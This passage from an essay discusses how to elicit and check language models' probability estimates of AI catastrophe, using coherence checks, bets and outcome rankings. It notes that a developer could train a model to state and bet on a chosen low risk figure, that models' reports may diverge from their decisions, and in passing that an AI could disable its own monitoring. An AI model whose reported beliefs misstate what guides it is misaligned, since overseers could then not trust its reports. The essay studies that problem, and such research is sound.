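| | AI researchers, 2023 | Language models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
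| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

The models agree far more closely than the researchers do, but this does not make their figure more reliable. Models learn from much of the same text, including reports of the survey itself, and 18 per cent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, so we should not count each one as a separate piece of evidence.

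Some of the variation is harder to explain as an echo. The typical estimate rose from 7.0 per cent for models costing $0.03 per million words or word fragments of input to 13.2 per cent for models costing $16, and more expensive models are usually more capable. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, but their estimates were closer to one another. More reasoning hardly changed the estimates, but it raised the upper end of the range that models gave as plausible. Kauk suggests that capable models might have some information about their own abilities, but warns that the results do not show this, because similar training could also explain why the newer models' estimates were closer together.

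These are all stated probabilities, and the best ways of checking them are unavailable. Yamin, Tang and colleagues could look up which patients were ill, and Sun and colleagues could calculate the correct probabilities. Nobody can compare a model's estimates of catastrophe with a set of past catastrophes, so nobody can test whether its decisions contain information missing from its reports. We can still check whether its answers stay the same when the question is reworded, whether its decisions change as its estimate rises, and whether its probabilities are consistent with each other.

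An observer could check the last of these by asking a model for four probabilities: catastrophe overall, catastrophe given general AI by 2040, catastrophe without general AI by then, and general AI by 2040. If the model answers 0.25 with general AI, 0.05 without it, and 0.50 for its arrival, the overall figure should be 0.15. If it answers 0.10 instead, the four answers do not express one set of credences. In their medical settings, Yamin and colleagues found that models typically did badly on this kind of check, including models that did well when their reports were compared with their decisions.

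A model that passed could still have credences at a different level. The second column of this invented example doubles the odds of catastrophe throughout and adjusts the credence in general AI to match.

| | Stated credences | Odds of catastrophe doubled |
|---|---|---|
| General AI by 2040 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Catastrophe, given general AI by 2040 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Catastrophe, given no general AI by 2040 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
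| Catastrophe overall | 0.15 | 0.26 |

Both columns obey the laws of probability. An observer could rule out the second if he knew that the model's credence in general AI was exactly 0.50. Tsakas does this with a drug trial in which the chance of receiving the drug is known, but there is no agreed chance that general AI will arrive by 2040.

Eliciting credences through choices might seem more promising for a model than for a person when the prompt sets the payoffs. Lena would pay nothing for a ticket that pays out if humanity goes extinct, because she could never spend the winnings. But a prompt can tell a model that points count equally whether or not humanity survives. If the model accepts this, extinction is no longer a null event for it, and its bets can depend on its credence in extinction.

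But the observer would have to know that the model accepted the stipulation. Suppose its credence in catastrophe is 0.10, but it values points after a catastrophe only a quarter as much as points otherwise, perhaps because its training has made it reluctant to profit from disaster. Its bets will reveal odds of 1 to 36 instead of 1 to 9, and the observer will infer a credence of 0.027. The observer could also ask the model to recommend precautions whenever the risk is above 5 per cent, and compare its answer with its bet. If the model recommends precautions but bets as though the risk were 2.7 per cent, at least one of the two responses reflects something besides its credence and the instructions.

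Training makes it hard to interpret even agreement between a model's stated probabilities and its choices. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues trained models to be coherent, using each model's own earlier probability as the target. A developer could presumably use a figure of its choosing instead, and train a model both to state a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe and to bet accordingly. The model's statements and choices would then agree on a number that came from the developer. Training can also widen the gap between choices and stated probabilities. Sun and colleagues found that rewarding models only for good decisions improved their decisions without a matching improvement in the probabilities they reported.

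Questions that nobody has trained the model to answer may be more informative. A developer who trained a model to give a particular answer to the famous survey question might not have thought to do the same for more obscure questions about power grids, laboratory accidents or the chance that an AI system could disable its own monitoring. If the model's answers to these implied a much higher risk than its survey answer, an observer would have a reason to distrust the survey answer, but would still not know which of the answers, if any, guided the model's decisions.

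### Ranking outcomes in pairs

Other studies ask models which of two outcomes they prefer. Yamin and colleagues describe the best-known example, *Utility Engineering* by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025). Its outcomes include a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and the model receiving a horse. These preferences are hypothetical, like those Karni and Schmeidler use, because a model cannot reduce poverty by saying it prefers that outcome.

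Hypothetical preferences and real choices differ less sharply for models than for people. Someone who buys a ticket spends money, but no patient is affected when a model in an experiment decides to treat one. The model's decision and its ranking of outcomes are both text written in reply to a prompt. A model's choices have real effects when it can run programs or send messages, and a ranking is useful evidence about those choices only if it helps predict them.

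There is some reason to doubt stated rankings of outcomes. When Yamin, Tang and colleagues asked language models how they weighed the two kinds of medical error, the stated weights predicted between 24 and 60 per cent of the models' decisions, depending on the model and on how the question was asked. Weights that the experimenters fitted to the decisions matched 61 to 82 per cent, though the fitting should give them some advantage. The comparison covers only stated weights for medical errors, so it does not show that rankings of outcomes in general are useless.

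If a model's rankings did guide its actions, they could provide information that its bets don't. An observer could find out whether points matter to the model in a catastrophe by asking whether it prefers "catastrophe and 100 points" to "catastrophe and no points". The observer could also ask it to compare the future as it stands with a lottery that gives a stated chance of avoiding catastrophe. If the model were indifferent when that chance was 0.90, and the lottery changed nothing else it cared about, its credence in catastrophe would be 0.10.

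That figure would be an absolute credence, and it would not depend on what points are worth after a catastrophe. But a model that had only learned to answer "10 per cent" could work out which lottery to name by arithmetic. To learn anything more from the comparison, an observer would need evidence that the same preference affected what the model did when no one had asked it for a probability.
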